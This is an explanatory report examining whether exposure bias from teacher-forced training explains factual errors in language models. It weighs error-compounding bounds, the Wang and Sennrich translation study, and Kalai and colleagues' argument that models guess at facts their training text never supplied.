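# Does exposure bias explain factual errors in modern language models?

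## How language models are trained, how they write, and what counts as a factual error

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks whose developers have adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, to fit a very large collection of books, web pages and other writing. These models write fluently even when what they write is false, as when they give wrong birth dates, nonexistent dissertations or made-up court cases.

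Researchers disagree about why language models make factual errors. One long-standing explanation is exposure bias. During most of its training, a model continues text that people wrote, but when it answers a question it must continue its own. Any mistake it makes becomes part of the text it continues, and supporters of this explanation argue that each mistake makes the next one more likely. One rival explanation is that the model never stored the fact or cannot retrieve it. Another is that developers trained the model on example answers full of facts unfamiliar to it, which taught it to make facts up.

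### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with all the preceding tokens as the prefix. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any text.

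Training adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, write the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, as an average over the N tokens of the training text:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log pθ(wᵢ | w₀ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, wᵢ for the true token at position i, and the part after the bar for the prefix. The loss at a position is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Every prefix in the formula comes from the training text, a procedure called teacher forcing. A bad prediction therefore raises the loss only at its own position, because the next position starts from the true text again. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that using true prefixes follows directly from the chain rule and the goal of making the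 training text as probable as possible.

When a model writes, there is no true text to supply the next token, so the software picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It then adds that token to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix, a process called autoregressive generation.

The sentence "Lindqvist was born in 1931 in Uppsala" is an example about an imaginary chemist. Each word counts as one token, and the probabilities below are also made up.

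| Prefix in training | True next token | Its probability | Loss | Prefix in generation | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | was | 0.50 | 0.69 | Lindqvist | was |
| Lindqvist was | born | 0.25 | 1.39 | Lindqvist was | born |
| Lindqvist was born | in | 0.80 | 0.22 | Lindqvist was born | in |
| Lindqvist was born in | 1931 | 0.02 | 3.91 | Lindqvist was born in | 1934 |
| Lindqvist was born in 1931 | in | 0.40 | 0.92 | Lindqvist was born in 1934 | in |
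| Lindqvist was born in 1931 in | Uppsala | 0.10 | 2.30 | Lindqvist was born in 1934 in | Uppsala |

The average loss is 1.57, and the date contributes the most to it. Training and generation use identical prefixes until the model produces the year. After that, the training prefix contains the correct year, 1931, while the generation prefix contains the model's own answer, 1934. How much this matters depends on how unusual the new prefix is. "Lindqvist was born in 1934" is false, but it is ordinary English, and the training text contains many sentences about people born in 1934. A prefix that has just repeated one phrase ten times is much less like ordinary written text.

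Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, warn that critics often conflate problems in generation with problems in teacher-forced training. Errors during generation can spoil the output of a model that has learned to predict well, while teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to predict well at all. They show the second problem with a small path-finding puzzle, in which the model must name the steps from a start to a goal. Training reveals the earlier steps of the answer, so the model learns to read each later step off the previous one and never learns to choose the first step, which requires looking ahead. The model's own errors during generation play no part in this failure.

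### The stages of training

Developers first apply the loss above in pretraining, on a very large body of general text, and a model acquires most of its knowledge of the world at this stage. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but poor at following requests, so developers then train it on pairs of instructions and example answers. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes this second stage, called supervised finetuning. The loss has the same form and the prefixes still come from the example answers, so supervised finetuning is also teacher forcing.

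In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes whole answers, a scoring system rates them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In Schmidt's general formulation, each token is an action and training maximises the expected reward over text that the model samples, so the prefixes are the model's own. A chatbot that has been through reinforcement learning has therefore met its own text in training. The common remark that language models never do so is correct for pretraining and supervised finetuning.

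### Which errors count

In this report, a factual error is a statement in a model's output that is false about the world. Most of the literature uses "hallucination" instead, but authors define it differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a page for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which comes close to factual error. Huang and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover both "factuality" hallucinations, such as naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, and "faithfulness" hallucinations, in which an answer departs from the user's instructions, a supplied text, or its own logic. In their example of a departure from a supplied text, a summary puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the passage names the Great Lakes region.

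In the benchmark *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and treat truth about the world as a separate matter. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document puts them, they count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, even though the Games did take place there. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its tests.

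Repetitive or incoherent text is also a different problem. Schmidt cites earlier work in which neural models gave substantial probability to strings like "I dont know" over and over. Such text is useless but may contain no false claims.

These distinctions matter because papers use evidence about one kind of error to support claims about another. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to its source. Their system, trained on medical text, translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". On unfamiliar subject matter, 33 to 35 per cent of translations were hallucinations, and a training method that uses the model's own outputs reduced this to between 26 and 29 per cent. This is decent evidence about translations unrelated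 to their source, but it has no bearing on whether a model can state a chemist's birth year. Yet Huang and colleagues cite it when they call exposure bias a "serious contribution to hallucinations" in large language models, and *BRIDO* (2025), a paper on summarisation, cites it to support the statement that exposure bias is a major source of hallucination in pretraining.

Arora and colleagues do something similar, to a lesser degree. Their abstract lists repetition, incoherence and hallucinations together as the problems to explain. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they measured text quality by how much the text repeated itself and how many different words it used. They only hypothesized that the accumulated errors would also show up as hallucinations.

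### Three claims in one

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the popular account of exposure bias. In their account, teacher forcing trains a model on flawless prefixes, but generation gives it imperfect ones, so an early mistake leads to more in a "snowball effect" that results in hallucination. Claims about exposure bias have become stronger over the years. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) said only that it "can be another contributor", while *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that the mismatch drives models into regions that training left undefined.

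The account bundles together claims that need separate support:

- The mismatch claim: training uses true prefixes and generation uses self-written ones. For pretraining and supervised finetuning this follows from the definitions, and nobody disputes it.
- The compounding claim: because of the mismatch, a model's error rate rises as its text grows. Only experiments can settle this, and the answer may differ between models and between tasks.
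- The attribution claim: this rise accounts for the false facts that people find in the output, or for a large share of them.

Each claim depends on the one above it, but can be false even if that one is true. A model might handle its own mistakes well, in which case the mismatch is real but harmless. Or errors might compound but mostly produce repetition, while false facts have another cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the true date is in autumn. Each answer is five characters long, so errors had almost no room to compound. One example can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a model can produce a false fact without first writing a long stretch of text.

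### Adding up and compounding

Writers use "compounding" for at least two things. One is that a longer text is more likely to contain at least one error, even if the error rate stays constant. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the usual calculation: with an error probability of ε at each token, the chance that a response of L tokens matches the correct one is about (1 − ε)ᴸ. For ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error is about 0.87. This is not evidence of exposure bias, because the calculation assumes that errors are as frequent on the first page as on the last. The model makes two errors on average in 200 tokens and twenty in 2,000. The formula also multiplies the probabilities of a correct token after a correct prefix, so it doesn't describe how a model behaves after an error. And it assumes a single correct response, although a biography can be worded in many ways and still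 be true.

Here, "compounding" means a rise in the error rate caused by the model's own earlier errors. According to Arora and colleagues, if ε is the average error per token on true prefixes, the total error over T tokens lies between Tε, without compounding, and T²ε in the worst case. For 100 tokens and ε = 0.001, these limits are 0.1 and 10.

An error rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. A long biography usually begins with well-documented facts and moves on to obscure ones, so its later sentences are harder to get right even if every earlier one is true. Length itself may also cause errors. Alansari and Luqman note that a model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, can spread more thinly over a longer text. A graph of errors against position therefore cannot establish that errors compound. To establish that, an experimenter has to change the earlier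 error and hold the rest fixed. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tries to separate these causes. It reports that earlier output affects later errors, more so in larger models, and argues that topic difficulty does not explain this effect.

### One biography, three predictions

Suppose that a user asks for a short life of Lindqvist, who in fact was born in 1931, and the model writes:

> Karin Lindqvist was born in 1934 in Uppsala. In 1955, aged 21, she joined the university's chemistry department. She won the Wallmark Medal in 1972.

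Suppose also that she did join the department in 1955 but never won the medal. The age is wrong because the date is wrong, and anyone who trusted the first sentence would calculate the same age. The medal error doesn't follow from the date. If the experimenter changes 1934 to 1931 and lets the model continue, the new age should be correct under any theory, provided the model can subtract. Whether the false claim about the medal still appears is more informative.

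The three explanations make these predictions:

- Exposure bias: the wrong date began as a small slip in prediction, and it makes later errors likelier, including the medal.
- A missing or unretrievable fact: the model could not produce 1931 and guessed, and each later sentence is as reliable as the model's hold on that particular fact, whatever the date says.
- Finetuning on unfamiliar facts: example answers taught the model to supply a date it did not have, and it will supply a medal in the same way, with or without the earlier error.

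More than one of these can be true of the same paragraph, since a model may guess the date because it doesn't know it, and then do worse because of the guess. But exposure bias does little to explain the date itself, because nothing in the prefix was wrong when the model reached "Lindqvist was born in". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar prefix about a real person, "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A model that has only been pretrained may complete it with an invented date if the true one is absent from its training text, even when that text contains no errors.

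## The view that teacher forcing makes errors compound

If a model wrongly writes that Karin Lindqvist was born in 1934, it generates the rest of her biography from text that contains the error. Supporters of the exposure bias theory argue that the model's error rate then keeps rising, because teacher forcing never trained it to continue from its own mistakes. Their best mathematical support comes from research on imitation learning, and their best experimental link to hallucination comes from machine translation.

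### The first statements

In 2015 the leading neural text generators were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Their outputs were short, such as an image caption or one translated sentence. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that an early mistake can put such a network in a state it never encountered in training, which can lead to further mistakes. They credited SEARN, an earlier method for learning sequences of decisions, with addressing the same problem. To reduce it, they proposed mixing the model's own words into the training prefixes.

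Later that year Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the problem exposure bias. They expected errors to accumulate quickly, even though their sentences were typically 10 to 30 words long. They also described a separate problem: training scores each word on its own, while evaluators score the whole output, for example by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Their method addressed both problems by having the model write part of each output itself during training and rewarding outputs that scored well as a whole. An improvement under this method therefore can't show how much harm training on true prefixes had done.

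Both groups reported better outputs, but neither counted false statements. They scored captions, translations and summaries by overlap with reference texts.

### The imitation-learning bound

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn a task by copying an expert. A self-driving car learns from recordings of a careful driver, which contain only views from the middle of the lane. If a small steering error takes the car towards the verge, the recordings contain no example of how to get back, so the car steers badly again and slowly drifts off the road.

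Arora and colleagues apply the same reasoning to text. The prefix corresponds to the position of the car, the next token to a movement of the wheel, and the people who wrote the training text to the expert driver. Training on an expert's recorded actions is called behaviour cloning, and they show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss. They could therefore take their limits on the total error over T steps, Tε and T²ε, from a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell.

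The upper limit is easiest to derive if each step has exactly one right token. Let ε₁ be the probability of a wrong token at step 1, ε₂ the probability at step 2 after a correct prefix, and so on, with an average of ε. A model that writes its own text has a correct prefix until its first mistake, so the chance that the first mistake falls on step 2, for example, is at most ε₂. In the worst case, every token after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T errors, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and none costs more than T. Adding these up gives:

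total error ≤ ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂ + …) × T = Tε × T = T²ε

The lower limit, Tε, is the total if mistakes have no effect on later steps. This limit is assumed rather than proven, since a model could in principle make fewer errors when continuing its own text than when continuing other people's.

With ε = 0.001, the expected number of errors depends heavily on what a mistake does to the tokens after it:

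| After a mistake | Errors in 100 tokens | Errors in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Later tokens are unaffected | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tokens stay wrong until the model recovers, with a 10% chance at each token | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| All later tokens are wrong, and the first mistake is equally likely at every step | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| All later tokens are wrong, and only the first token carries any risk | 10 | 40 |

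The last row reaches the upper limit. All of the risk falls on the first token, which is wrong 10% of the time in the 100-token case. One text in ten is then wrong from beginning to end and the other nine have no errors, so the average is 10 errors per text. This requires that mistakes come early and that the model never recovers from them. Without recovery, doubling the length roughly quadruples the errors, but with even a 10% chance of recovery at each token, it roughly doubles them.

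The worst case can occur. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell built an artificial three-state task in which errors grow with the square of the length. They also describe a known remedy, which is to let the learner ask the expert what to do after its own mistakes. The learner's total error then grows only in proportion to length, provided that no single bad action adds more than a fixed amount of error.

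Two assumptions in the derivation fit ordinary prose badly. One is that each step has a single right token. This is closer to the truth in step-by-step problem solving than in a biography. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) applies the assumption to problems where a rule fixes the correct sequence of steps. The model predicts each step from the true earlier steps during training, but from its own earlier steps when it is used.

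The T²ε ceiling also assumes that a step can add at most one error. Arora and colleagues measure error by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which has no upper limit, so the ceiling doesn't strictly apply to the near-quadratic growth they reported in text from GPT-2.

For factual errors, the main uncertainty is whether the model recovers after a mistake. After wrongly writing "Lindqvist was born in 1934", the model has to write a place name, and the wrong year doesn't make "Uppsala" harder to produce. The bound is consistent with both a model that never gets another fact right and one that gets the next fact right.

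### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

A simpler argument, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, has reached a much wider audience. It uses the calculation from the previous section, in which a text of n tokens, each wrong with probability e, is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For 500 tokens, the formula gives a 61% chance of a fully correct text if e is 0.001, but only 0.7% if e is 0.01. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 post in which LeCun called autoregressive models "exponentially diverging and doomed", while *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by LeCun.

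The algebra is correct, as Miranda says, but it depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. None of these assumptions concerns training. The formula applies equally to a typist who hits a wrong key once in a hundred strokes while copying a manuscript and to a model trained only on its own text. The argument is about long outputs in general, and its validity doesn't depend on whether the model was trained with teacher forcing.

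The formula doesn't support the claim that errors compound either. If errors do cause further errors, it underestimates the share of perfect answers. Suppose a model makes an average of five errors per 500-token answer, so e is 0.01. If the errors are independent, 0.7% of answers are perfect. But if a mistake sets off a run of 50 errors in one answer out of ten, and the other nine contain none, the average is still five and 90% of answers are perfect.

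Arbuzov and colleagues reply that the formula treats all tokens alike. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. They call these key tokens and include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic among them. Local grammar and the preceding words largely settle the rest. They therefore use two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

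Here k is the number of key tokens. If 45 tokens out of 500 are key, each with an error probability of 0.01, and the rest are never wrong, the chance of a fully correct text is 64% instead of 0.7%.

This slows the decay but doesn't stop it. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, a 5,000-token text has 450 of them, and its chance of being fully correct falls to about 1%. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than n and may stop growing altogether, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. That may be true of an argument, but it is less plausible for a biography, where almost every sentence adds a new name, date or place. They call their account "a synthesis, not a derivation", and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their stronger point is that current models write coherent text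 over many pages and often correct themselves midway, which is hard to reconcile with steady exponential decay.

Miranda questions the assumption that errors are permanent. In Miranda's alternative, a model moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of returning at each step. If it goes off track with probability 0.01 and returns with probability 0.1, the chance that it is on track settles at about 91%, however long the text. Miranda mainly has in mind models that work with an automatic checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, which rejects a bad step so that the model can try again. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas with real success rates but reports no results. A chatbot asked for a biography usually has no such checker, so the model would have to recover on its own.

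### What training on true prefixes guarantees

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. This connects a model's error on true prefixes to the text it writes for itself. It is therefore mathematically wrong to conclude, as the theory of exposure bias suggests, that we can learn little about that text from low error on true prefixes.

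Even a perfect model has some loss, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The excess loss is the part of a model's loss that a perfect model would avoid. Let ε now stand for the average excess loss per token on true prefixes, which is a difference in log probability and not an error rate. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the excess losses at all T positions add up to a single quantity for the whole text:

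KL(true texts ‖ model's texts) = Tε

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the true one. It is zero only if the two are identical. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the two can differ on any particular event A:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(Tε/2)

P(A) is the probability that a true text has any given property, such as containing a wrong date or becoming incoherent on the second page, and Q(A) is the probability that a text written by the model has it. The right side contains only the teacher-forced loss, yet the left side includes text that the model wrote entirely by itself. For 100 tokens and an excess loss of 0.001, no property can be more than 22 percentage points more likely in the model's texts than in true ones. More generally, Cao and Vempala (2025) state in *Provable Long-Range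 Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, with unlimited computing time, maximizing the probability of the next token is the same as maximizing the probability of whole documents.

This is consistent with the T²ε bound. Pinsker's inequality limits how many texts go wrong, whereas the T²ε bound also accounts for how many errors each bad text contains. Both bounds can hold for a model that gets one text in ten wrong from start to finish.

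The guarantee is also too weak to settle anything about real models. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality rules nothing out once Tε reaches 2. That takes 200 tokens at an excess loss of 0.01 per token, and only 20 tokens at 0.1. Nobody knows a real model's exact excess loss, because nobody knows what loss a perfect model would have, but comparing two models gives a minimum. If a newer model's loss is 0.1 lower per token on the same text, the older model's excess loss is at least 0.1, and the inequality rules nothing out for any text by the older model longer than a sentence or two.

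A single missing fact can do the same. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its excess loss at the date is ln 365, or about 5.9. That alone pushes the limit past 1, and the failure occurs on a true prefix. The inequality also requires the software to draw tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities (sampling at temperature 1), so it doesn't cover software that always picks the most probable token.

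Cao and Vempala prove a version for a window of k tokens that the model writes after a prefix of real text. Their bound depends on k and not on the length of the document. They also prove that training recurrent networks of suitable size to the lowest possible loss produces models whose windows no checker of limited size can reliably tell from real text. But every window starts where real text ends, so if a model writes a document from the first word, these results cover the tenth page only if k spans all ten pages.

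#### When the model can match its expert

Foster and colleagues directly address the old quadratic bound. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, and assume that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by at most

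8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate models and R the highest total score possible. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the score is 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for any other, R is 1 however long the answer is. If the score adds up over steps, R grows with length, but the shortfall still grows only in proportion to length and not with its square. This holds when the model uses the same weights at every position, as the transformers behind current language models do.

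The older analysis put an upper bound on the average error per step and multiplied it by the worst damage a mistake could do. Foster and colleagues analyze whole sequences instead. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they are in the same situation, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the sequence. Moving from the expert's prefixes to the learner's own therefore adds no extra penalty.

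People who write text are less predictable, and the guarantee is weaker for experts whose actions vary. The shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate, and if scores add up over steps, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length. But the same limit applies to learners that can ask the expert about their own mistakes. In this setting, practice on self-written text therefore has no general advantage over teacher forcing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lack of such practice is the root of the problem.

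The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Performance did not fall significantly on longer tasks with a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. Small transformers that had to close open brackets in the right order did get worse as the sequences grew, but Foster and colleagues attributed this to the task itself, since longer bracket sequences needed a more complex network.

#### When it cannot

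No real language model can match the distribution of all human writing exactly. When Rohatgi and colleagues drop the assumption that a model can, errors compound again. They construct cases in which a good model is available but next-token training picks a worse one, and the gap between the two grows with the length of the text. They measure how far a model's distribution is from the true one, with zero meaning identical. Ignoring a constant factor, if the best available model is at a distance of 0.001, the trained model can be at 0.5 for text of 500 tokens.

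But in their account, errors compound because the model is too limited to represent the truth, and changing the prefixes doesn't fix that. They prove that any method that adds up a loss for each token faces the same growth in error in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert about its own mistakes. Comparing whole sequences can avoid this growth, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. So in theory errors could compound in real models, but the theory doesn't establish how much they do, and it gives little reason to blame teacher forcing alone.

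### Hallucinated translations

Most papers that connect exposure bias to hallucination rely on Wang and Sennrich. They trained German–English translation systems on medical text and tested them on computing manuals and other IT text, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Each system first went through ordinary teacher forcing. They then trained it further with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model writes several translations of a sentence, a formula scores each one by its overlap with a human translation, and training shifts probability towards the better ones. In symbols, the method reduces

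Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

where x is the German sentence, y the human translation, ỹ a translation that the model wrote, and Δ the penalty for differing from y. The sum runs over the model's own translations, of which they drew four for each sentence. The prefixes in this stage are therefore self-written.

Two bilingual judges rated the translations for fluency and whether they conveyed the source. The table gives the share of hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects. "Candidates kept" is the number of partial translations that the software carries forward at each step before it chooses the best one. Smoothing is a common adjustment that stops training from pushing any token's probability to 1.

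| Candidates kept | Teacher forcing | With Minimum Risk Training | Teacher forcing, smoothed | Smoothed, with Minimum Risk Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 35% | 29% | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 37% | 33% | 39% | 32% |

The reductions are statistically significant in the main comparison, which keeps four candidates and uses 500 translations per system. On medical text, the teacher-forced systems hallucinated in only 1 to 2% of translations.

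In a further test, Wang and Sennrich gave the teacher-forced model a German sentence and measured the probability it assigned to each token of the correct translation and of a "distractor", a random English sentence of the same length from the medical test set. On unfamiliar subjects, the model assigned clearly higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable. So if the model began a translation with a stock medical phrase, it could continue with text unrelated to the German with little loss of probability. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap between correct translations and distractors. On medical text, the correct opening had a much larger advantage in probability, so hallucinations seldom began.

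This is good evidence that these systems relied too heavily on their own previous words, as the theory of exposure bias predicts, but weaker evidence of how much harm that did. The further training changed the prefixes, but it also replaced the goal of predicting each token with a score for the whole translation, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Part of the improvement also came from how the judges classified errors, because they counted a translation as a hallucination only if it was at least partly fluent. For example, the teacher-forced system translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines". After the further training it wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", a garbled copy of the German word for a denier. Wang and Sennrich reasonably prefer this attempt to a complete invention, but it was still wrong, and it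 wasn't counted as a hallucination because it was less fluent.

Even if the whole reduction came from removing exposure bias, only about a fifth of the hallucinations were eliminated. The rest may have other causes, or the further training may have removed only some of the bias. Subject matter had a far larger effect. The same teacher-forced systems hallucinated at least 17 times as often on unfamiliar subjects as on medical text, although the mismatch between training and use was present in both. With a single candidate, the setting closest to how a chatbot writes, the reduction was only three or four percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 200 translations per system.

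Translation also differs from answering factual questions. The translation model had the German sentence as input throughout, and the failure was that it stopped using it. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for Lindqvist's birth may have no source text to use. The translation systems were also small, and each was trained on text from one field, while current language models are trained on text about almost every subject. Wang and Sennrich claim only that exposure bias is "partially to blame".

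### How recent papers use this evidence

Surveys have continued to list exposure bias as a cause of false statements, usually without new experiments. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives it one sentence and one citation in a long list of causes. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a small factual error makes later errors more likely, and that factual accuracy therefore declines with length in long summaries and in reasoning that combines several facts. They cite Wang and Sennrich, who did not test long summaries or reasoning of this kind.

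Mohsin and colleagues also express the theory as an inequality, in which the probability of a later error is at least its usual value plus a measure of how far the text has drifted. They give no proof, and the inequality can't be true in general. They measure drift with a KL divergence, which can be larger than 1, so the inequality would sometimes require a probability greater than 1.

Two papers from 2026 show how background sections repeat the claim from earlier work. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, a paper on recognising emotion in speech, presents error accumulation under teacher forcing as a known failure. It cites work from 2015 to 2022 for this and acknowledges that Schmidt questioned the size of the effect. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* cites Ross and Bagnell for errors that build up with length, and concludes that a model in unfamiliar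 territory "inevitably degenerates into hallucination". Ross and Bagnell's result describes the worst case, so it can't support "inevitably".

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures how much the predictions of a small image-and-text model differ from those of the larger model it learned to imitate. It adds up these differences, first on true prefixes and then on prefixes that the small model wrote, and finds that the gap between the two totals widens as the text gets longer. That supports compounding, but the study compares the small model's predictions with the larger model's, not with the facts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* attributes the decline it studies to self-conditioning, in which a model errs more because its own earlier output is in the prefix, and treats this as a property of autoregressive generation itself. If that is right, errors could compound even in a model never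 trained with teacher forcing.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) cites Wang and Sennrich for the link to hallucination, but it also cites a 2021 study by He and colleagues in which models partly recovered from errors that the experimenters inserted into their text. When models partly recover, the total number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

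## The view that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it

Language models often give false answers to questions that take only a few words to answer. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek wrote "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In February 2026 the same researchers tested four leading models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave false answers to about 28% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 to about 30%, GPT-5 to about 44% and Grok 4 to about 47%.

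Compounding can explain little of errors like these, because it begins only after a first error. A grader who marks a short answer as right or wrong counts that first error and ignores any that follow. Suppose answers are five tokens long and the model has a 1% chance of error at each token after a correct prefix. At most 5% of answers are then wrong, whether one error leads to four more or to none. If 40% of answers are wrong, the model's error rate after a correct prefix must average at least 8% per token.

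One gap in the argument is that many current models, including GPT-5, write a long private text before answering, which developers call thinking, and a mistake in that text could make even a one-word answer wrong. But models that answer immediately make the same kind of error. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is not a reasoning model, and it gave three false dates for Kalai's birthday.

The alternative explanation for factual errors is that training never supplied the fact, or that the model stored it but can't produce it when asked.

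### Facts that training never supplied

Nothing in a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday that its training text left out. In a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and again in a 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues explain why the model states a date anyway. They prove that writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid.

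They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and they assume that the training text contains no errors at all. The judge in their argument sees one text at a time. Half of these are valid texts, drawn with the same frequencies as in training, and half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

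error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their true total probability.

The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- Accepting an error. The model gives every such text a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judge's test. The model therefore writes these errors at least twice as often as the judge meets them.
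- Rejecting a valid text. If δ is zero, the model writes texts from below the threshold as often as they occur in true text. But it gives each valid text down there a probability of at most 1/|E|, which adds up to at most |V|/|E|. Errors must make up the rest.

For example, suppose a user asks for the day and month of Karin Lindqvist's birth, which the training text never mentions. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of its test, so its error rate is 50%. The formula then gives a minimum error rate in writing of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

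A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would be badly calibrated, since it would put all its probability on a reply that seldom follows such questions in the training text. Its δ would be close to 1, and the formula would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining works against this solution. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all accepted texts together would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have a δ near zero. They therefore hold that false statements are unavoidable only for models fresh from pretraining. A database that answered the questions it contained and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never make a false statement.

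#### The floor set by facts that appear once

Training text mentions some birthdays many times, others once and most never. To estimate how often a model will be asked about a missing birthday, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It takes the share of observations that have occurred exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of further questions of the same kind will be about birthdays missing from that data. The model can only guess at these, and almost every guess will be wrong.

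The exact version of this floor is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, m is 364. With s at 20%, N at 100 million and δ at zero, the floor is about 18%. They also prove that a well-calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so in this setting the floor is close to the best that such a model can do. With a million examples the floor falls to about 8%, and with a thousand it vanishes.

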